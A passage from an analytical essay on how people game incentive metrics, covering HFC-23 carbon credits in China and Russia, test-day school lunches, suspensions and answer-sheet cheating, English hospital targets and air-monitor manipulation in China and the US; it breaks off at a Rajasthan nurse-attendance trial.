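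Schneider and colleagues also warned that companies might design plants with a very high ratio to earn more. They called 4% "worst practice", since DuPont had reached 1.37% at its plant in Louisville. They would have preferred to pay for destruction from an international fund, outside the credit market. Failing that, they wanted a maximum ratio of 2%, no credits for new plants, and a deduction for the scheme's effects on the HCFC-22 market.

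Governments accepted part of this argument. According to SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*, delegates at the 2005 climate conference in Montreal acknowledged that credits for new plants could raise world production of HCFC-22 or HFC-23. The Board revised AM0001 to cover only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. Each plant could claim credits only for HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level in those years, and only for a ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 up to its lowest annual level or 3%, whichever was lower.

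With limits of 10,000 tonnes and 3%, the plant in the example could earn no more than 3.51 million credits a year, even if its operator raised the ratio to 5%. But the operator still had no reason to go below 3%, because a lower ratio would earn fewer credits. The Board had in effect assumed that without credits a plant would have kept its past ratio throughout the project, which could last 21 years if the operator renewed it twice. The CDM Methodologies Panel later acknowledged that the rules did not account for the ratio falling as technology improved.

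So the Board only partly ignored the waste ratio as a cause. It knew that operators could raise the ratio above its old level and had guarded against that, but it assumed that the ratio they would have run at without credits was constant. An operator who kept his ratio at the limit when he would otherwise have let it fall produced a cobra effect in the strict sense.

The choice of reference years also gave plants a chance to raise their limits. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that operators had known about the scheme since 2003, but the reference period ran to the end of 2004. They cite evidence from the legal scholar Michael Wara that some plants increased their HFC-23 in that period to get higher limits. The output limit was easier to inflate because it was based on a plant's highest annual output, so one year of unusually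 high production was enough. The ratio limit was based on the year with the lowest ratio, so a single year of extra waste would usually not raise it.

### What the monitoring reports showed

In the spring of 2010 the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, asked the Board to change the rules. Its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, analysed the reports of the 17 projects that had received credits by February 2010.

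Eleven plants ran at or slightly above their ratio limits most of the time. Before the scheme, most of these plants' ratios had varied much more. Carbon Market Watch thought it statistically very unlikely that so many plants would do this by chance, and this seems right. Operators do best by running exactly at the limit, since below it they lose credits and above it they waste fluorine on gas that earns them nothing.

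Some operators reached the limit by lowering their ratios. Plant 306, in Changshu, China, had a limit of 2.88%, and its operators had expected to make more HFC-23 than they could claim for. Instead, it ran at 2.90% in 2007 and 2.89% in each of the next three years. This shows that the operators were aiming at the limit, but not that they would have gone below it without credits. Three other plants sometimes ran below their limits and gave up credits, perhaps because their operators hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to exploit it.

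HCFC-22 output also followed the credit rules. Plant 767 made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached the rules' limit for the year, and then cut back. It shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped at the limit, two that produced less and six that produced more. So many plants would be unlikely to stop at the limit if customer demand had determined their output.

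The most informative reports come from two plants that used up their output limit early and so could earn no credits for one whole reporting period each, however much HFC-23 they made. At both plants, the ratio fell well below its limit during that period. At plant 1105, also in Changshu, it averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, while output stayed within its usual range. In periods when the plant could earn credits, its ratio was above the limit.

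This is the strongest evidence because it compares the same plant with and without the reward, whereas a difference between two plants might come from their age or equipment. A period without credits also shows what operators do when the limit doesn't matter to them, which clustering at the limit can't show. Plant 1105 also showed that it could run at 1.1% without cutting production.

But two reports out of 162 are very little evidence. Nobody assigned the periods at random, and both came after a plant had reached its limit, so something else, such as the catalyst, may have changed. At the second plant, number 0151 in Mexico, output probably changed too. Munnings and colleagues identify it as one of two plants whose monthly production fell below a quarter of its average after they reached the limit. Because the ratio also depends on how heavily a plant is running, only plant 1105 gives a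 reasonably clean comparison.

Even there, critics overstated the effect. The Environmental Investigation Agency wrote in *Ethically Bankrupt* that plant 1105 had received about twice as many credits as it would have under the best operating conditions. But the plant could not earn credits above its lowest ratio in the reference years, which was 1.64%. At that limit it would have earned about half as many credits again as at 1.1%, so about a third of its credits would have been excess, which is still a lot.

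In the journal article *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used data from the same projects and reached similar conclusions in milder terms. He wrote that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real". Lambert Schneider also co-wrote the 2004 warning and later worked on the Russian cases below, so much of the critical research involves one man. However, his data came from public reports that others could check.

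### The replies

The CDM Methodologies Panel responded to the request in July 2010 and did not accuse anyone of manipulation. It noted that the ratio differs between plants and changes over time for ordinary technical reasons, and that operators save fluorine by keeping the ratio low. It also observed that some plants provided a real benefit by destroying HFC-23 above their limits without earning credits for it. But it agreed that some plants might have produced less HCFC-22 without the scheme, and it asked for further investigation into whether operators could adjust their processes to raise the ratio.

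The earlier calculation showed that the saving in fluorine was small. That saving could explain why a plant with no prospect of credits would reduce its ratio, but it could hardly persuade an operator to give up credits worth many times as much.

The World Bank rejected the criticism more firmly. Through one of its carbon funds, it had agreed in 2006 to buy almost 130 million credits from two Chinese plants, including plant 306, for €775 million. In August 2010, five days after the Executive Board ordered an investigation, the Bank published a defence of the projects. In *Ethically Bankrupt*, the Environmental Investigation Agency quotes the Bank's main arguments to rebut them.

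The Bank's first argument was that plants outside the scheme had an average ratio of 3.7%, so the plants in it were cleaner. But scientists had inferred that ratio from HFC-23 in the atmosphere and from reported production, without measuring it at the plants. Their lead author told the agency that several possible errors could change it dramatically. Even an accurate average for other plants would not show how the credited plants would have run without credits.

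The Bank also said the plants that stopped at their output limits had been running close to capacity. This is plausible for some of them, since each plant's limit was its highest past output. But it doesn't explain why plant 767 shut down completely and restarted on the first day it could earn credits again.

The Bank's third argument was that credits brought in less money than HCFC-22 itself. At €8 a credit and a ratio of 2.88%, the credits for each tonne of HCFC-22 were worth about €2,700, of which a Chinese plant kept about €940 after tax. That was less than HCFC-22's record price of €1,626 a tonne, as the Bank said, but more than the €600 that remained from selling the HCFC-22 after paying for raw materials. In any case, total sales don't affect an operator's decision about whether to lower his ratio, which depends on the credits he would lose and the small amount he would save.

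Munnings and colleagues made the more serious objection that critics had counted the excess credits but not the emissions that plants cut without receiving credits. The limits stayed fixed while HCFC-22 production in developing countries grew, so a plant might have emitted more without the scheme than its limits allowed it to claim. For 12 plants in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013, they compared the credits with several projections of what the plants would have emitted without the scheme. In their middle projection, plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted anyway, almost equal to the 5,941 tonnes that they cut without receiving credits.

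In tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the projections range from a net increase of 147 million to a net reduction of 555 million. The 555 million reduction is for an ideal scheme in which nobody responds to perverse incentives. For the scheme as it probably operated, the range is from an increase of about 118 million to a reduction of 503 million.

The high projection seems too favorable to the scheme. It applies a forecast for all developing countries, including their new plants, to existing plants, which had limited room to expand. All the projections also multiply each plant's 2002 emissions by a growth rate. None is based on a plant cutting its ratio to 1.1%, as plant 1105 did when it had no credits to earn. Munnings and colleagues say they can't rule out that the credit rules affected observed emissions, and that firmer conclusions would require more data.

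Their argument is a good reason not to treat every HFC-23 credit as worthless. But the total number of credits can be right even if there is a cobra effect at individual plants. If one operator keeps his ratio artificially high and another destroys gas for which he gets no credit, the excess credits at the first plant could offset the missing credits at the second.

### Russia after the safeguards

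The Kyoto Protocol had a second credit scheme, Joint Implementation, for countries with their own emission targets. A country that issued a credit had to cancel one of its own emission allowances, so a country with a tight target that issued a bogus credit would have to cut its emissions somewhere else. Russia had far more allowances than it needed because its industry had shrunk after the fall of the Soviet Union, so it could issue bogus credits without making such cuts. It could also approve its own projects. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that 97% of all Joint Implementation credits were issued without international review.

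Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, another carbon-market researcher, examined HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) at two Russian sites. SF₆ is used mainly in electrical equipment, and some of it escapes as waste during manufacture. Under the Kyoto rules, one tonne of SF₆ counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that waste SF₆ at the HaloPolymer plant in Perm rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%. Destroying the waste from every 100 tonnes of saleable SF₆ therefore earned about 404,000 credits instead of 48,000.

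Press accounts disagree about when this happened, mostly because the new rules were backdated. Scientific American gives the 16.9% figure for 2008 to 2010, and Yeo writes that the plants began making more waste when they joined the scheme in 2008 and 2010. A BBC report, which The Daily Star ran as *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, says that all the projects increased the amount they destroyed in 2011. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) gives the fullest chronology.

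| Project | Limits on what it could claim | New calculation backdated to | What happened to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 and SF₆ at Kirovo-Chepetsk | Used for 2008 and 2009, dropped in June 2011 | January 2010 | Rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 |
| HFC-23 at Perm | Used for 2008 and 2009, dropped in June 2011 | January 2010 | Rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011 |
| SF₆ at Perm | None | Not applicable; credits ran from January 2008 | Reported well above earlier levels |

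For the first two projects, then, the rise came in 2011, and 2010 is only the year from which the new calculation applied. The rise at the SF₆ project in Perm is harder to date. Developers prepared the project in 2011, and a version of its design document, UNFCCC's *SF6 destruction at JSC “HaloPolymer Perm”* (2011), is dated 2 November 2011, but the project claimed credits back to 2008. If the 16.9% does cover 2008 to 2010, either the plant produced that waste before the project had approval, or someone overstated the figures afterwards.

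Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the Russian plants received 28–33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of the credits they received for periods without limits. Most of the increase came from generating more waste gas per unit of useful product rather than from making more of the product.

The records also contain errors that an auditor should have caught. In some periods the plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had made, and the auditor, Bureau Veritas Certification, did not object. According to the original documents for the first two projects, the plants were already destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme, but the 2011 revisions stated that they were not, and a different auditor approved each version. According to Russia's national inventory, the country emitted 28 to 53 tonnes of SF₆ a year before the projects began, but the two SF₆ projects claimed to cut 93 to 199 tonnes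 a year. Unless the inventory was far too low, the plants were making extra gas to destroy or reporting gas that never existed.

Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, denied that the country's projects had broken the rules and said that auditors had validated them all, according to a BBC report in The Daily Star. He may be right about the rules, since a project whose rules no longer limited the waste ratio could raise that ratio without breaking them. Kollmuss said that she and her colleagues could point to the facts but not prove fraud. The two companies did not answer *Nature*'s requests for comment.

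These are poor examples of a cobra effect, even though waste rose far more abruptly than in China. The first two projects had used limits designed to prevent such a rise, then dropped them during a public controversy about plants elsewhere doing the same thing. Anyone who approved that change could easily have known what would follow. When the projects then raised the ratio, they were gaming a known target, helped by a national regulator that had little reason to stop them.

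### What regulators did next

The Executive Board reacted faster to the Chinese evidence. By late August 2010 it was reviewing requests for more than nine million credits from six projects, and it suspended AM0001 that year, according to CDM Watch's *Note on the Proposed Methodology Revision for AM0001* (2011). Its advisers proposed a maximum ratio of 1% or 1.4%, and an output limit based on average past production rather than on the highest year's production. The Board's revised rules set the maximum ratio at 1%.

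Even plant 1105 had not gone below 1.1%, so under a 1% limit every plant would earn the full 1% whatever its operator did. Unlike under a 3% limit, an operator would gain nothing by keeping the ratio high. In the earlier example, the plant would earn 1.17 million credits at either ratio. The Board had removed the ignored cause from the metric without needing to know how each plant would have behaved.

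But credits still rose with output, up to the limit. CDM Watch objected that at 1% the credits could still be worth more than the cost of making HCFC-22, and it asked for 0.2%. At 0.2%, the plant would earn 234,000 credits, worth $2.34 million at $10 each. Burning 300 tonnes of HFC-23 would cost about $350,000 if the plant had already paid for its incinerator, so destroying the gas would still be profitable.

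The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* also describes an exception that would let a plant use a ratio of 1.2% if it also destroyed HFC-23 from production lines that didn't qualify for credits. Before recommending the exception, the panel looked for ways to abuse it, as Manheim advises regulators to do with any new metric. In one example, an eligible output of 30,000 tonnes would earn an extra 702,000 credits at the higher ratio, provided the plant destroyed HFC-23 equivalent to at least 702,000 tonnes of CO2 from its other lines. If a small line of 2,000 tonnes produced the equivalent of only 468,000 tonnes, the operator would have a reason to make it produce more HFC-23. (The panel says that raising that line's ratio from 2% to 2.5% would be enough, but 2,000 tonnes would need a ratio of 3%.) The panel therefore recommended a minimum size for such lines and a rule that they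 must already exist, so that nobody would build one just to qualify.

The new limits applied to existing projects only when they renewed their crediting periods, and for the 12 plants Munnings and colleagues studied, the first periods ended between 2013 and 2016. By then the main buyers had left the market. European companies had used 46.4 million HFC-23 credits in 2009 alone, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010). In June 2011 the EU adopted a ban on using these credits in its carbon market after April 2013, and New Zealand's ban began in December 2012. Credit prices fell from a peak above €24 in 2008 to below €1. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) reported that many projects could no longer afford to take part.

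Ending the payments stopped the excess credits but also removed the plants' reason to destroy the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would emit about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the scheme and went back to releasing their HFC-23. China offered subsidies only to plants that had taken part in the scheme. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, world emissions of HFC-23 reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, equivalent to 254 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The end of the credits can't explain all of these emissions, because many newer plants had never been eligible for them.

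China approved HFC-23 credits for its domestic carbon markets in 2013. The Verified Carbon Standard, which sets rules for voluntary credits, published a method for HFC-23 that year and withdrew it in 2014.

Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer has required its members to capture and destroy HFC-23, which also undermines the case for paying credits. As Kollmuss and colleagues explain, AM0001 counted destroying the gas as an extra reduction only if no national regulation required it, or if a plant did more than the regulation demanded. Under that rule, if a country wrote the Kigali requirement into law, a plant there would earn no credits for complying, and its operator would again save money by making less HFC-23.

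## Statistical studies of schools, hospitals and air monitors

The waste-gas reports contained one fairly clean comparison, between periods when a plant could earn credits and a period when it could not. Schools, hospitals and air monitors produce far more data, so researchers can repeat this kind of comparison hundreds or thousands of times. They choose something the incentive would not obviously affect, such as the calories in a school lunch, and check whether it changes when the incentive applies.

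If a cause the regulator left out changes when the metric is measured, somebody is probably responding to the incentive. The timing doesn't show why, though, because a cook might serve a bigger lunch on test days out of sympathy for nervous children. Finding out whether the goal suffered usually takes a separate measurement.

### School lunches on test days

In Virginia, a school faced sanctions if fewer than 70% of its pupils reached minimum proficiency on the state's tests. The state wanted pupils to learn more, but a score also depends on how alert a child is that day. Experiments had found that glucose briefly improves mental performance, and in *Food for Thought*, Figlio and Winicki (2002) investigated whether school districts were taking advantage of this effect. They used daily menus the US Department of Agriculture had collected from a random sample of 23 Virginia districts in the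 spring of 2000. Seven of these districts had at least one school under threat of sanctions.

| Average calories in a school lunch | Week before | Testing days | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with a threatened school | 761 | 863 | 745 |
| Other districts | 835 | 793 | 834 |

Figlio and Winicki estimate that testing raised the calories in school lunches by 140 in threatened districts relative to the others, with a standard error of 49, after allowing for permanent differences between districts. None of the other nutrients they measured rose significantly, so the lunches were no healthier.

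About a third of the 140 calories comes from a 47-calorie fall in the districts that faced no threat. The incentive doesn't explain that fall, so chance may have affected both groups. The rise in the threatened districts alone is about 93 calories, which is still probably too large to be chance. Figlio and Winicki also repeated the analysis as if the tests had taken place in each of six other weeks that February and March. The largest effect they found was 60 calories, and none was statistically significant. The main estimate stayed between 121 and 158 calories whichever single district they left out.

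The main alternative explanation is that schools were giving anxious pupils a treat. Judging by sales in one district, children's favourite lunches were pizza, cheeseburgers and tacos, and schools served one of these on 35% of testing days and 34% of other days. But these percentages cover the whole sample, so a fall in the unthreatened districts could offset a rise in the threatened ones, as happened with calories, which hardly changed overall.

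If districts did plan the larger lunches, this is close to a cobra effect in the strict sense. Figlio and Winicki point out that the education authorities who judged the schools did not audit school meals, because that was the Department of Agriculture's job. An education official could easily have assumed that lunches would stay the same.

It is much less certain that the lunches raised scores. Among the threatened districts, each extra 100 calories on test days was associated with a pass rate 11 percentage points higher in mathematics, about 6 points higher in English and history, and 2 points or less in science and writing. Figlio and Winicki urge caution because the sample is small. The mathematics figure also seems too large to come from 100 calories, an eighth of a lunch, and a district that planned its menus around the tests may have prepared for them in other ways. Lunch also could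 not have helped pupils on any test they took that morning.

Later research has found that subsidized school meals can raise test scores, which makes it more plausible that a few richer lunches could do so. But children who eat properly all year may also learn more, which the state would want, so this research doesn't show the effect of a few richer lunches alone.

### Suspensions during the testing window

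A school can also raise its average score by changing which pupils take the test. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes how Figlio looked for this in Florida. He studied 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils, covering 504 schools over four years. In 60% of them, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other.

Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for 2.35 days on average and higher-achieving pupils for 1.91. Schools punished lower-achieving pupils more harshly all year, so this difference alone is not evidence of gaming. But the gap grew substantially during the testing window, and only in grades with high-stakes tests.

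Comparing two pupils from the same incident rules out many other explanations. The weaker pupil may more often have started the fight, but that should be as true in October as in test week. Stress is harder to rule out. Teachers in the tested grades may lose patience with struggling pupils as the tests approach, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody was trying to keep those pupils out of the tests.

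Jay Greene, an education researcher who had also studied Florida's tests, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal. The number of incidents supports his view of the effects. Schools averaged about 21 a year, and only some of those fell near the tests, so longer suspensions can't have removed many pupils from a typical school's results. The true number of incidents could be higher, since the study left out those in which a school suspended only one pupil.

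Whether this was a cobra effect depends on what Florida's officials expected. By 2002, several studies had found that schools under threat were classifying weak pupils as disabled, which could exempt those pupils from the tests. Officials aware of these findings knew that the average score depends on which pupils take the test, even if they hadn't thought of suspensions.

In 2002 Florida began to base rewards on improvement rather than overall performance. This gives a school less reason to exclude a pupil from the tests for scoring badly, but the school still gains by excluding pupils it expects to improve less than the others. A spokeswoman for the state's education department said the change meant that keeping low achievers out of the tests would no longer help a school, which seems too optimistic.

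### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Teachers can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) looked for this in Chicago, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000. Jacob and Levitt reasoned that a class whose teacher cheats will often have a large jump in scores, followed by little or no gain the next year. Its answer sheets may also contain blocks of identical answers, or show pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

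Either sign can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes would show both if nobody cheated. In the simplest version of their method, the minimum number of cheating classes is

N(cheat) = N(both) − N × S × A

Suppose a study looks for two signs of cheating in 4,000 classes: a jump in scores and odd answers. Of the classes whose answers look normal, 5% have a jump, and of the classes without a jump, 5% have odd answers. Chance alone would give 10 classes with both signs (4,000 × 5% × 5%), so if 200 have both, at least 190 cheated. The full method also allows for some natural correlation between the two signs.

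Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in about 200 classes a year, or 4 to 5% of the total. This is probably too low, because the method can't easily detect subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time. The suspicious answers don't seem to come from teachers concentrating on a single topic, such as fractions, which could also lead a whole class to get the same questions right. They were no more likely to cluster in one topic than answers in other classes.

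The cheating also increased with the incentive to cheat. From 1996 Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and required pupils in some grades to reach a minimum score before moving up. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low achievers, but not in classes with average or better pupils.

Unlike the lunches, which really do help children answer more questions correctly, changing students' answers falsifies the metric itself. Chicago also knew about the problem. In the mid-1980s, a researcher there had 23 suspicious schools and 17 comparison schools take a second version of the test under tighter control, and the suspicious schools did much worse.

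The evidence of intent is also stronger than for the lunches or suspensions, since it is hard to change a block of answers by accident. Pupils in the classes with suspicious answers had apparently learned much less than their scores suggested. Those classes lost most of their gains the following year, while classes with similar gains but normal answers kept most of theirs.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

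In England, a single set of targets led health service trusts to improve their figures through causes the regulator had left out, to game causes it knew about, and to report false figures. Trusts are the organizations that run hospitals, ambulances and other care, and from 2001 to 2005 the health service gave each one an annual rating of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as naming and shaming. Managers of trusts that did badly also risked losing their jobs.

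In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) collected evidence of how trusts responded, and they call all of these responses gaming. The last column below divides the responses further, which involves some guesswork about what the health department had considered.

| Response | Target | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department | See patients within four hours | Ignored cause |
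| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | Find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours | Ignored cause |
| Refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead | See a family doctor within 48 hours | Ignored cause |
| Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while waits were being measured | See patients within four hours | Known factor |
| Reportedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns | Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Known factor |
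| Cancelled or delayed follow-up eye appointments | See new patients sooner | Known factor |
| Recorded slower ambulance responses as under eight minutes | Reach 75% within eight minutes | False report |
| Deliberately misstated waiting lists | Limit waits for hospital treatment | False report |

The evidence that somebody in charge overlooked the cause is strongest for the appointment rule. Prime Minister Tony Blair was apparently surprised when a voter raised it during the 2005 election campaign, though officials in his government may have known more than he did.

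The extra staff are harder to classify. Any health official knows that more doctors mean shorter waits, but the extra staff would still count as an ignored cause if the department assumed that hospitals would have the same staffing in measured and unmeasured weeks.

The number of ambulance calls normally falls unevenly as response times get longer, but at some trusts it spiked at eight minutes. The spike strongly suggests that staff had changed times of eight to nine minutes to fall within the eight-minute limit. An official inspection found such "corrections" at a third of ambulance trusts. Waits in emergency departments also peaked at the four-hour limit, though less sharply. That peak is weaker evidence of false reporting, because staff hurrying to treat patients just before the limit would also cause it.

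Ambulance trusts could also choose which calls counted. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. As a result, some patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases that had been classed as life-threatening.

A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the real number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which a reward for one task draws effort away from another. Here it did more harm than many of the more elaborate ways of gaming a target.

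The improvement may still have been real. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004, even though more people were using them. The National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, found that shorter waits had also made patients more satisfied.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use star ratings, so they can be compared with England. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had reportedly waited more than 12 months for hospital admission. The figures were 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and waits in those countries had not generally improved. England may have differed in other ways, and its trusts had more reason to understate their waits. But auditors who spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only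 three. Misreporting can't account for most of the difference unless it was far more common than the spot checks suggested.

Patient surveys also suggest a real improvement. In the survey described earlier, 69% of patients said an emergency department had seen them within four hours. Two years later, 77% said so, when the official figure was 96%. Hospitals couldn't change patients' answers, so the rise is useful evidence even though the surveys and the official figures disagreed about the level both times.

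Bevan and Hood say nobody knows how far the reported gains were genuine, or how far worse care elsewhere offset them, because nobody systematically audited the data. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the targets worked and wrote that English waits fell "sharply and steadily". He seems right that waits fell, but the size of the fall is less certain, and shorter waits don't show that care improved as a whole. One study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

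### Automatic air monitors in China

In China, local leaders can lose a promotion over poor environmental results, yet local governments have run most of the monitors. One remedy for this conflict of interest is to have machines report the readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after automation, which cities adopted on different days. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a new monitor starts working, so a jump in the readings must come from the change in monitoring.

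Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Compared with the new readings, the old ones had been about 26% too low.

Falsification may not explain all of the missing 26%. Automation changed the instruments as well as removing people from the reporting, and the old methods may have missed some particles. Greenstone and colleagues call the earlier information "biased and imperfect", which covers both possibilities. They also found that people searched online more for face masks and air filters after automation. This suggests that the old figures had led people to protect themselves too little, but it doesn't show why those figures were low.

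If officials had been writing down false numbers, this was closer to Chicago's altered answer sheets than to a cobra effect. Automation makes that kind of fraud harder, but a monitor still measures only the air that reaches it. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an got into monitoring stations and blocked the air inlets with cotton gauze, which changed what the machines measured, so they didn't need to alter the readings. A court convicted them the following year.

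Spraying water or sweeping the streets around a monitor would exploit the same weakness more subtly. The reading would be accurate for the air at the inlet, and people next to the monitor would breathe slightly cleaner air, but the reading would not represent the rest of the city. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the machine, so detecting this requires a second measurement somewhere else.

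In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between readings from local government stations and those from US embassy and consulate monitors in five large cities. Readings from different neighbourhoods can differ without any tampering, so a constant difference would be weak evidence of manipulation. A gap that widened whenever local officials had more to lose would be better evidence.

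### American air on unmonitored days

An accurate air monitor can still give a misleading average if it runs only on certain days. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles one day in six, and for years it published the dates in advance. If a county's readings are too high, the EPA declares it in "nonattainment", which brings stricter rules for factories and can cost the local government federal highway money.

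The goal is clean air every day, and the metric is average pollution on monitored days. The EPA's calculation is valid only if those days are like the others. It ignores any special effort to reduce pollution on monitored days, which is suspected of lowering the average.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements of airborne particles from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites with a six-day monitoring schedule. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of a natural cause.

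Zou found no such gap near sites that measured pollution every day, or near more than 800 monitors that follow the six-day calendar but track pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that later closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although the official calendar continued.

After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running and hardly changed on other days. People had therefore been briefly cutting pollution on monitored days, which were one in six, rather than shifting it to other days. The air had been slightly cleaner on monitored days and no dirtier on the rest, so any harm came from counties avoiding stricter rules.

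A gap of 1.6% would seldom matter. But the gap was over 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, which was the annual limit at the time. If a county recorded 14.5 on monitored days and its level was 7% higher on the other five days in each six, its true average would be about 15.3, which is over the limit even though its recorded average is under it. This assumes that the gap lasts all year and that ground-level particles change as much as the satellite readings, which cover the whole column of air.

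Zou doubts that factories could coordinate such cuts by themselves. Local governments could, and he found one way they may have done so. Many issue warnings on bad-air days that ask people to drive less and use less energy. These warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings out of the 6,232 he examined, so they can't explain much of the gap. They also don't prove bad intent in any single case, since the air may well have been bad that day.

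The EPA Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) compared estimated pollution on days when monitors were on and off from 2014 to 2020. It found larger gaps, but at different kinds of site.

| Monitoring schedule | Extra pollution when off, Zou | Extra pollution when off, Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | None detected | About 4% |
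| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not significant | About 9% |
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |

The results for daily sites don't conflict, because the two studies examined different things. Zou checked whether pollution near daily monitors followed the six-day calendar. The Inspector General looked at days when a daily monitor was off. A local agency might switch off a monitor to hide bad air, but heavy smoke might also disable it.

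The results for sites that run one day in three are harder to reconcile, partly because the two studies cover different periods and use different data. The Inspector General's estimates combine satellite data with weather and ground monitor readings, so they may behave differently on days when the nearest monitor provides no reading. Zou's satellite measure doesn't have this problem, so his result is more convincing for the sites he studied. However, he did find a significant gap at one-in-three sites far from any daily monitor.

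The Inspector General also tested sites individually. Pollution was significantly worse on days off at 151 of 423 intermittent sites, or 36%, but at only 22 of 609 daily sites, or 4%. A conventional significance test would flag only a few per cent of sites by chance. The office said its results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

It recommended that the EPA give the calendar only to the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors and to their laboratories. The EPA agreed and has acted on this. Factories will find it harder to learn the dates, but the local governments that Zou suspected can still get them. Anyone who learns one date can also work out later ones by counting forward, because the cycle is fixed. Random dates would prevent that, but the EPA had chosen a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

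Monitoring every day does more to prevent this. Zou found no gap where a daily monitor stood beside an intermittent one. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for intermittent monitoring. The local agency also still controls when the monitor runs. In 2022 the EPA's air-quality office found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were off more often on high-pollution days than on other days. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect the air to get worse.

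The Inspector General's other recommendation, which the EPA also accepted, was to regularly compare monitor readings with independent estimates of pollution. This comparison can flag a site if its agency either timed the pollution or switched off the monitor, but someone would still have to visit the site to find out which.

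## Randomized trials of incentives

Zou could look for manipulation around American air monitors only because the EPA happened to run many of them one day in six. Researchers running a randomized trial don't need such a coincidence, because they choose by lottery who gets the incentive. Apart from the incentive, the two groups differ only by chance, even in causes of the metric that nobody has thought of. If the researchers also measure the goal without tying rewards to that measurement, they can see whether the goal improved along with the metric.

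A lottery doesn't show how people raised the metric, though. For that, researchers need records of what people did, such as attendance registers or answers to individual exam questions.

### Paying for attendance

In 2002–03, researchers visited government health posts weekly in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India. The posts were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes what happened when the district tried to reduce these absences with fines.

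Seva Mandir, a local non-governmental organization, put time-stamping machines in health posts chosen by lottery. A nurse had to stamp a register on the wall three times a day. Among posts with one nurse, Seva Mandir monitored 33 on Mondays, when the district required every nurse to be at her post, and left 39 unmonitored for comparison. Among posts with two nurses, it monitored the second nurse three days a week at 16 posts and left 12 for comparison. A nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. After a second such month, the district would suspend her.

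The district wanted nurses at work, and its metric was the number of unexcused absences in the register. Field officers checked attendance separately by making unannounced visits and photographing the nurse if they could find her.

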